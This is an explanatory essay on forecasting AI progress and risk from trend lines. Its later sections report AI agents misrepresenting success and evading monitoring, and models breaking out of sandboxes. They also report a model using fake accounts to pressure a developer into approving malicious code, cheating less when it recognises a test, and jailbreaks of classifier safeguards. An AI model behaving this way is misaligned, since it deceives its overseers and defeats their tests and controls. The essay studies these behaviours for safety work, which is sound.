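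Even the shape of Anthropic's change is in dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's graph and suggests that it contains a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. This is compatible with METR's earlier argument against a jump alone. But if part of the rise was a jump, a straight line drawn through it is too steep for forecasting the following year.

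### OpenAI's loss record

The largest failure so far from extending a trend line was in forecasting pretraining loss. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Cotra and Denain found that the yearly fall in loss rose from 0.022 to 0.156 in February 2026 when they fit two lines to the data.

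A forecaster who extended the first line in February 2026 would have predicted that the loss would fall by a further 0.022 × 0.75, or about 0.017, by November, nine months later. The second line gives a fall of 0.156 × 0.75, or 0.117. The forecaster would have missed 0.10 of that fall, or about 86 percent. At the old pace, the loss would not have reached its November level until the middle of 2031.

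A difference of 0.10 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 10 percent higher than forecast, for example 0.46 instead of 0.42. How much this matters depends on which abilities come with it, and the old line gave no information about those either.

The ratio of seven between the two slopes is also only one estimate. Techkoll reports that METR got ratios of about four to ten, depending on how it fitted the trend. Even with a ratio of four, the old line would have predicted only a quarter of the fall.

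#### The earlier trend was not very smooth

The losses reported by overfeed.news fell unevenly, rather than at a steady 0.022 a year, the slope of the fitted line. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Most of the remaining period was nearly flat.

Even with a correctly drawn trend line, a forecaster who had only those two models in the spring of 2023 would have expected rapid improvement and been disappointed for almost three years, while one who started in 2025 would have expected almost no improvement and been too pessimistic.

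The plateau, too, had an exception in GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025. thezvi notes that its loss was about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI had therefore achieved part of the 2026 improvement a year earlier by building a larger model. A chart of the lowest loss so far would show some of the fall in 2025 and make the later break less striking.

#### Anthropic's curve

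On December 4, 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses, which gave forecasters a second company to examine. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly than OpenAI's, possibly in part because Anthropic's loss had already been declining while OpenAI's was comparatively flat.

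Anthropic and OpenAI measured their losses on different texts, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not the loss values. Anthropic's old trend would have been a better guide to 2026 than OpenAI's, mostly because it was already steeper.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

gw's explanation was a backlog of pretraining research, which OpenAI applied all at once. The evidence for it includes a public remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. gw reports that Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The date is close to METR's breakpoint. gw also estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Since outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, there was time for a few successive increases in scale.

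Research progress can accumulate unnoticed because some methods bring large gains only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations but 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A company that develops several such methods but cannot yet complete a large run will see little benefit until it does, and will then gain from all of them in the same model.

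More computation could have produced much of the fall without any new methods. Under the power law L = aC⁻ᵇ, with the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier, lowering the loss from 0.91 by 0.117 requires about sixteen times the computation. A company whose computing capacity quadruples each year would need two years to grow that much, not nine months. But if it had spent those two years training models of about the same size, it could catch up in one step. With an exponent of 0.1, a fourfold increase would be enough. These figures show only that two years of postponed growth is a plausible amount, not how much computation OpenAI used.

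The delay and the extra computation are hard to separate, and gw's account includes both. The company's computation figures and its results from training the older designs at the new scale would help to separate them.

AI assistance is the explanation with the most serious implications, because it could sustain itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI believes this is meaningfully speeding up research, but expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

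The change seems too large for AI assistance alone to explain. If AI assistance doubled the pace at OpenAI, as METR estimates it roughly did for progress at Anthropic, the loss would have fallen by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, whereas the fitted line fell by 0.156 a year. The comparison is imperfect because METR's estimate concerned ability scores, not loss, but it leaves much of the fall to be explained by other causes.

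Pachocki's expectations also suggest that AI did not cause most of the 2026 improvement. According to Lorica's summary, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If AI had already caused most of the improvement, Pachocki would probably have described that burst as under way. AI could still have helped in less dramatic ways, such as finding the faults that had held up the large training runs.

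Finally, the break could be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the shape. A small test set makes each loss less certain, but all 13 models were tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and its effect mostly cancels out when the models are compared.

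Two other measurement problems could distort the result more. The change of tokenizer may make the plateau look flatter than it was. And because the test text is code, a company that added more code to its training data would lower this loss faster than its loss on ordinary writing. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, on a different text, which somewhat eases both worries. But Anthropic's break is milder, which suggests that part of the sevenfold change comes from OpenAI's history or its way of measuring.

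Delayed work and a large increase in computation are the best-supported explanation for the steep line at present, with AI assistance as a smaller contributor. If that explanation is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog. It will soon be easy to tell which pace holds. Starting from the model at about 0.76, OpenAI would need five or six months at the new pace, or about three years at the old pace, to reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki singled out.

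### Loss changed trend but the ability scores did not

According to Techkoll's summary of METR's December 5 note, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, changed trend when OpenAI's loss did. If lower loss makes models more capable, the sudden improvement in loss should have sped up these scores too. Extending the trend the ECI had followed since 2024 would have predicted its 2026 scores reasonably well, even though the loss forecast failed that year.

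In 2024, by contrast, the ability scores began rising faster while the loss stayed nearly flat, as with GPT-4o and o3. METR's researchers think their proposed second factor, skill at using additional output tokens, may explain both cases. The balance between that skill and loss has varied over time among OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the two factors.

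The hypothesis explains why the trends can diverge, but if it is right, the ability scores stayed so close to a straight line only by coincidence. Suppose that in 2025 better use of tokens added 13 points a year to a model's score and lower loss added 1. If the contribution from loss then grew sevenfold, to 7, the contribution from tokens would have to fall from 13 to 7 to keep the total at 14. A company could cause this by moving researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no evidence yet that OpenAI did so.

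The indices may also be slow to show a change among the most capable models. According to the notes on Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks in the ECI were below that model's level, which made its score more uncertain. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, a large improvement can look much like a small one. A break in the ability scores might then appear only after Epoch AI added harder tests.

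METR published the hypothesis as a research note, which gets less review than its reports and may not represent the organisation's view. The hypothesis would gain support if models with equal loss but different skill at using tokens differed in score by the predicted amount.

### How often other technologies have jumped

A forecaster who has no theory of a technology can still ask how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in nearly forty historical trends, in an investigation completed in 2020. It measured each jump by the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, clearly produced jumps of more than a century. Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or less certain.

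These counts show that very large jumps happen and that forecasters should allow for them. They do not mean that a quarter of technologies will have one, because AI Impacts included many trends that somebody had suggested might contain a jump, so its sample has more of them than a random selection would. A single trend can also contain several jumps, and many of the records cover a century or longer, so nobody can turn ten events in this sample into a yearly probability for an AI benchmark.

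The survey also looked for jumps in level, but many of the changes since 2024 have been changes in slope. Its main counts would not include a trend that sped up sevenfold without a single large jump.

One of its trends was the official air speed record, which excludes rocket aircraft such as the X-1 that were dropped from bombers. The record had risen by about 16 miles per hour a year since 1903. In March 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, equal to about 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The previous records gave no sign of a jump that large. Ten years earlier, Puckett had used the shape of the drag curve and the thrust of the engines to predict a jump of 300 to 350 miles per hour.

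## Do measures of risk change as smoothly as measures of ability?

A model's dangerous abilities are the harmful things it can do if it tries, such as breaking into a computer system. Its tendency to misbehave is how often it does something unwanted when it has the chance. The total harm it causes in use depends on both, and also on how many people use it, what they ask for and which safeguards are in place. Any of these factors can change sharply while the others stay steady.

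A rough formula keeps them apart:

expected harmful cases = N × q × s

The number of harmful cases is N × q × s, where N is the number of occasions on which the model could cause a particular harm, q is the share of those occasions on which it tries, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. If a new model raises s from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, harmful cases increase 500-fold even though the model is no more inclined to misbehave. A 500-fold increase in N has the same effect without any change in the model. Similarly, drag increases with speed even when the drag coefficient stays constant.

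### Rare failures and many users

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous answer to each query. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no such answer. After release, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 such answers. The developer would need to run about 3 million tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one before release.

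A test with no failures can therefore still be followed by many failures in use. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. At just under that rate, a billion queries would produce nearly 3 million failures.

Growth in use can also look like a change in the model. If one answer in a million is dangerous, the chance that at least one has occurred is 10 percent after about 105,000 queries and 90 percent after 2.3 million. A service whose traffic grows quickly may go from no incidents to several within weeks, and outsiders could easily blame a model update.

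Anthropic encountered a real case of this when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 would have had a 2 percent chance of including any of them. The search also missed a group of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A chart of known incidents can therefore turn upward because someone searched more thoroughly.

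Common misbehaviour is much easier to track. For the research organisation Transluce, Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). About 2 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. That is around 170 sessions for each behaviour, enough to estimate each rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. If either rate doubled, a second study of the same size would show it clearly.

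### Forecasting the worst query

The one-in-a-million example gives every query the same risk. In practice, most queries are almost harmless and a few are far more dangerous, so a forecaster needs to know how dangerous the worst ones will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate this from small tests.

They start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas a single answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so even a query that failed to produce the behaviour carries information. They then apply extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. It describes the largest values in a sample, which follow one of three patterns under fairly general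 conditions.

Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as a Gumbel tail. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and let S stand for the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, a Gumbel tail gives a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score at which S equals 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

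If we write p as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same fraction, which is three quarters in this invented example. The first three rows stand for results from a test with 1,000 queries, and the last three are forecasts.

| Number of queries | k for the worst query | Chance that this query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 1 in 100 million |
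| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 1 in 79 |

Unlike the Prandtl–Glauert rule, which gives impossible pressures near Mach 1, this formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1. As the number of queries grows, k shrinks toward zero and the forecast approaches 1 without exceeding it, though the forecast can still be badly wrong.

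Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries with a version of Claude trained only to be helpful. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used small subsets of the queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set, and compared the forecasts with the actual highest probability.

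Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72 percent came that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both of those figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts are therefore close, but some are very far off, and a developer would not know in advance which kind it had.

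A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, most of them harmless, and did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In a second set of tests, on the model's own choices, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a job and a personality, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method, on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one,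 and these are the cases where a developer would most need an accurate forecast.

Watching only the worst query can miss a risk that builds up over many queries, each unlikely to cause harm. If a user sends 10,000 different queries and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

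All these forecasts depend on later queries resembling the ones in the test. But people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries spans six. They think the method would extend smoothly, but they report that its overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further. Each forecast also describes how risk grows with N for one fixed model and doesn't predict q and s for the next one.

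### Better agents, worse results

Some changes in q have been abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from what the designers wanted. In one task, the agents controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The more capable agents learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the cars behind them waiting.

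Pan and his co-authors built nine such flawed rewards across four simulated environments. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, as in the motorway task, and others covered only part of the situation. With five of the nine, more capable agents did worse by the designers' true standard. In four cases the drop came from a sudden change in behaviour as the agents became more capable. The designers could not have foreseen the drop from the flawed reward, because the agents kept getting better at earning it.

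These experiments show that a tendency can change sharply with scale, but not how often it will. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, and the agents were tiny compared with today's language models, so four out of nine is not an estimate of the chance of a sharp change in a new model.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found an abrupt change in language models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment happens when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study that flaw. The researchers produced emergent misalignment with a simple adapter, a small set of extra parameters that added a single direction to the model's internal activity.

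That direction rotated abruptly within a short stretch of training steps. When the researchers amplified the adapter's effect, harmful answers became much more common over the same stretch. As with induction heads, a change inside the model accompanied a change in behaviour. But the change was measured over training steps, not model size, so the result does not mean that a slightly larger model would suddenly become misaligned.

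### A flawed reward with a smooth curve

Training a model on a flawed reward can change its behavior gradually, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate each answer. The predictions are imperfect, so too much of this training produces answers that get high predicted ratings but that people would dislike.

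Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers let one large reward model play the part of the true judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then chose or trained answers to please the imitations and recorded the true judge's score. When they generated many answers and picked the one that the imitation liked best, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants. The score rises, levels off and falls. These constants changed smoothly with the size of the imitation, so the researchers could predict them for sizes they had not tried.

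With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first unit of d raises the score by 0.9, the second by 0.7 and the third by 0.5. Each gain is 0.2 smaller than the last, so a forecaster who noticed the pattern would correctly expect the score to peak at d = 5 and return to its starting level at d = 10. Extending the first gain alone would lead a forecaster to expect the score to keep rising. Early data contain almost no such sign of a coming sharp break.

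A likely reason for the difference is that Gao and his co-authors averaged over many questions, and the answers to some can go wrong before others, while the motorway agents had only one task. Each agent either discovered the strategy of blocking the slip road or didn't. If this is the reason, a company's average score for unwanted behaviour may change smoothly even when one kind of misbehaviour appears suddenly, just as average loss can fall smoothly while models acquire individual skills abruptly.

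### Does recognising a test grow with model size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters here because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability increases with model size as a power law, based on 15 models from four families with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

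Researchers usually measure this with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no simple power law within two families. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's best score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. It rose again to 0.754 at 14 billion and fell to 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, the score declined steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

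The studies disagree partly because they included different models. The 2025 study left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, and it used Gemma 3 instead of Gemma 2. One reason to suspect the Qwen models was that their training data was contaminated with benchmark questions. But leaving out a family that breaks a pattern makes the pattern look more general than it is, and Gemma 2 breaks it as well. The later study is the better guide for forecasting a new family. Both studies measure only how much information a probe can read from a model's internal activity, and the model's behaviour may not depend on that information to the same degree.

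### A twelvefold fall between versions

Training choices can change a risk metric substantially without any increase in scale. Turner and colleagues raised the share of harmful answers to as much as 40 percent in models of fixed size by training them on bad examples from a narrow domain. Anthropic's recent models have moved in the opposite direction, toward lower risk.

Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, deliberately weakened so that a model could get out. It measures the share of scenarios in which a model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a share of 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2.

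Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot plot the rate against scale. But Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software vulnerabilities, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain its lower rate of sandbox-breaking. A forecast that sandbox-breaking would increase with cyber ability would have been wrong about the direction. The drop from 3.3 to 3.1 percent, though, is not evidence of a continuing trend, because Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to distinguish those rates reliably.

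The large fall may have occurred because newer models have learned to behave better, or because they have learned to recognise the test. A similar argument followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that, during one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about how much of newer models' better behaviour comes from improved training and how much from awareness of being tested.

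### When the model recognises the test

The second explanation has become harder to dismiss. In the METR research note *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

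A small calculation shows what this could do to a trend. Let a be the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and r₀ its rate when it does not. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose two models misbehave 1 percent of the time when they classify a task as a likely test and 30 percent of the time when they don't. If the older model classifies half of its tests this way, its measured rate of misbehavior is 15.5 percent. If the newer model does so for 96 percent of its tests, its measured rate is 2.2 percent. The measured rate falls about sevenfold, yet both models misbehave 30 percent of the time in ordinary use, where neither classifies any task as a likely test.

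The numbers in that example are invented, and real ones are scarce. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected Anthropic's figures for the share of audits in which a model's awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. The share was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic barely reports whether those choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates.

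peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. The experiment used a task in which models were tempted to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

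A forecaster would report that cheating fell by two fifths between the models using the version without the line, but by almost nine tenths using the version with it. Even the 34 percent may understate cheating in ordinary use, since the model could have recognised the trap on its own.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so these results can be compared with the audits. From version 5.1 to 5.2, the share of audits that awareness influenced rose by 8 percentage points, while the effect of the added line grew from 4 points to 27. Awareness may therefore increase fairly gradually while its effect on behaviour jumps. The evidence for this comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the research very tentative.

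Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent had to respond safely to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

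So the direction of the error seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is about. An agent that believes its persistence is being tested may push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary use. Models tend to behave better when the trap is obvious. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that planted such traps in real software projects, found that awareness of the test typically suppressed scheming, meaning covert action toward a goal the designers did not intend. In some cases, though, models took the bait even after recognising the test. DeepMind deliberately gave these models conflicting goals, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would scheme.

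A forecaster could reduce the problem by plotting behaviour in real use instead of test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests, and Hsu and Arnesen say the company has started to track the gap between the two. But real use is a poor place to discover rare and serious failures, and monitoring may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. In May, AISI correctly forecast the direction of this change but not its speed.

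### Cyber ability

This problem affects trends in dangerous ability less, because a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the test. A failure to break in is weaker evidence that the model can't, since it might have held back.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from about 10 percent in early 2024 to about 50 percent in 2025. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long they take people, was doubling roughly every eight months. If that trend continued for another year, models could complete tasks nearly three times as long. The success rate is a worse basis for a forecast because it can double only once more before reaching 100 percent.

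Later models suggest that progress comes in uneven steps. In Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model released to a limited group. These comparisons don't use AISI's scale of task length, so they can't confirm or refute the eight-month doubling. But they show that a forecast over one model generation depends heavily on which two models the forecaster compares.

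*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A forecaster who watched for training in hacking would have had no warning. General coding ability was a better sign, though it would not have shown how strong the new skill would be.

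Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of open source software so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. A large rise in s therefore came with a small N. Safeguards can also improve in steps. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models, they needed several hours, about 40 times as long.

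Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, its cyber performance was therefore similar to Opus 4.8's. A chart of what the public could do in cyber with Anthropic's models would have stayed almost level when Fable 5 came out, despite the large advance in the underlying model. If an attacker found a reliable way past the classifiers, the chart would jump to the level of Mythos 5 without any new training, and nobody could have predicted the date from the trend in the model's ability.

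## Can testing ahead replace forecasting?

By 1941, engineers knew why drag rose near the speed of sound and could estimate where the rise would begin on a new wing. That November, Ralph Virden, a Lockheed test pilot, died after failing to pull a P-38 fighter out of a high-speed dive. Anderson counts Virden as the first person to die from the effects of compressibility.

Nobody could have predicted what would happen in such a dive from the wing's critical Mach number alone, because the danger came from the wing and tail acting together. A wing produces lift by pushing air downward, so the air that reaches the tail is sloping down. When the diving P-38 went well past its critical Mach number, its wing lost lift and turned the air down less. The air then met the tail at a greater angle (two degrees greater if the slope shrank from three degrees to one), so the tail produced more lift and pushed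 the nose further down. Meanwhile the pilot's elevator controls, which should have raised the nose, felt locked.

Lockheed consulted several aerodynamicists, including von Kármán, but by Anderson's account only Stack diagnosed the problem correctly. His remedy was a flap under the wing, for use only in these conditions. Unlike ordinary dive flaps, which slow an aircraft down, this one maintained the wing's lift, so the air behind the wing kept flowing at its usual angle and the tail worked normally.

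A pilot who meets trouble in level flight can usually reduce power and slow down, but in the P-38's dive, the trouble itself made the dive steeper. Raising the speed in small steps is safe only if the pilot can still stop speeding up when something goes wrong.

### Why the tunnels stopped short of Mach 1

Engineers would have preferred to find such problems in a wind tunnel, but the tunnels of the 1940s failed just where designers most needed them. A model takes up part of the tunnel's cross-section, so the air has to speed up to get past it. Once the air in the narrowest gap reaches the speed of sound, a stronger fan can't raise the speed upstream any further. Engineers call this choking. If friction is negligible, the largest share of the cross-section that a model can block at Mach number M is

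1 − M × [6 / (5 + M²)]³

| Mach number | Largest share the model can block | Frontal area in a round tunnel eight feet across |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8.6% | 624 square inches |
| 0.85 | 2.0% | 147 square inches |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 64 square inches |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 15 square inches |

Anderson writes that in 1947 no wind tunnel data existed on the problems of transonic flight beyond about Mach 0.85. A year earlier, Puckett had written that tunnel results became unreliable at about Mach 0.95. Model size may explain part of the difference, since a model for Mach 0.95 can have only about a tenth of the frontal area of one for Mach 0.85. Tunnels worked again well above the speed of sound, and Corneliussen notes in *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture* that NACA already had effective supersonic tunnels by then.

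The Bell X-1 was built to collect data inside the gap. Stack had sketched a similar research aircraft in 1933 and calculated from his own tunnel measurements that it could reach 566 miles per hour, but NACA did not help him find a builder. Engineers from Langley fitted the X-1 with instruments, planned each flight and studied the measurements afterwards. The pilot could light and shut down each of its four rocket chambers separately. On 14 October 1947, Chuck Yeager shut down two of them after passing Mach 0.85, tested the controls at about Mach 0.95, and relit one before passing Mach 1. He did not encounter the violent shaking and loss of control that some engineers had feared.

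Most American researchers still expected tunnels to supply most of the knowledge in the long run, because tunnel tests were safer, cheaper and more convenient than flights. Just after the war Ray Wright, a Langley physicist, calculated that slots along the walls of the test section could solve the problem. Air that would otherwise squeeze between the model and the wall can spread out through the slots. Wright had used subsonic theory, but in a small trial tunnel the slots also allowed smooth running at low supersonic speeds, which the engineers apparently discovered by luck. Langley then converted two large tunnels, eight and sixteen feet across.

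### What a scale model has to match

A small model is a good substitute for an aircraft only if air flows around both in the same way. Aerodynamicists know which numbers must match for this to happen. One is the Mach number. Another is the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the air with the effect of friction:

Re = ρVL / μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the wing and μ the air's viscosity, or resistance to flow. A one-tenth scale model at full flight speed in ordinary air has the right Mach number but a tenth of the right Reynolds number, so its boundary layer may separate in the wrong place. Compressing the air to ten times its normal pressure makes it ten times as dense but barely changes its viscosity, so both numbers match those of the full-size aircraft. Langley's Variable-Density Tunnel used compressed air for this purpose at low speeds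 and, in Corneliussen's judgement, worked fairly well for its time. Another Langley tunnel, thirty feet by sixty, avoided the problem because it could hold an entire small aeroplane.

An engineer with a suitable wind tunnel can also change the speed without changing the scale model. If drag looks odd at Mach 0.80, the engineer can try 0.79 and 0.81, then repeat all three the next day. AI developers have only partial equivalents of these tests.

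### Small training runs as models of large ones

Developers test new training methods on small models because small runs take little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Training one of the smallest takes less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

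Lourie and colleagues used a scaling law to revisit a design question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The question was whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range, should go before or after each main processing step. They trained at least 128 models of each design at each of three sizes, fitted the scaling law to the two smaller sizes, and checked it on the largest. Putting the layers before each step worked better over the sizes they tested, as the field had concluded.

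What would happen in much larger models depended on an assumption about the floor, the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove. If both designs have the same floor, putting the layers first remains better. If each has its own, the other design appears to overtake it eventually. Two invented curves show why small models can't settle this:

L = 1.0 + 2.0 × r^(−0.333)

L = 0.5 + 2.5 × r^(−0.246)

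Here r is a model's size as a multiple of the smallest one. Up to r = 8, roughly the range that Lourie and colleagues used for fitting, the curves differ by at most about 0.02. A researcher would need very precise measurements to choose between them in that range, even though one curve's floor is twice the other's. The difference grows to 0.10 at r = 64 and 0.33 at r = 10,000.

Pretraining loss is the closest thing in AI to a number that must match between a test and the full-scale system, since models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities at equal loss. Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks this relationship, so they recommend their method for comparing designs but not training data. This seriously limits its use in forecasting, because developers change their data from one generation of models to the next.

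Small AI models also can't reach the conditions that matter most. A wind tunnel can blow air at Mach 0.90 past a wing an inch wide, but nobody can train a 4-million-parameter model to the loss at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, because the loss a model can reach depends partly on its size. Small runs can show which training method is better and supply points for a trend, but the transition usually lies outside their range. Fine-tuning can sometimes bring it within range, as Snell and colleagues showed.

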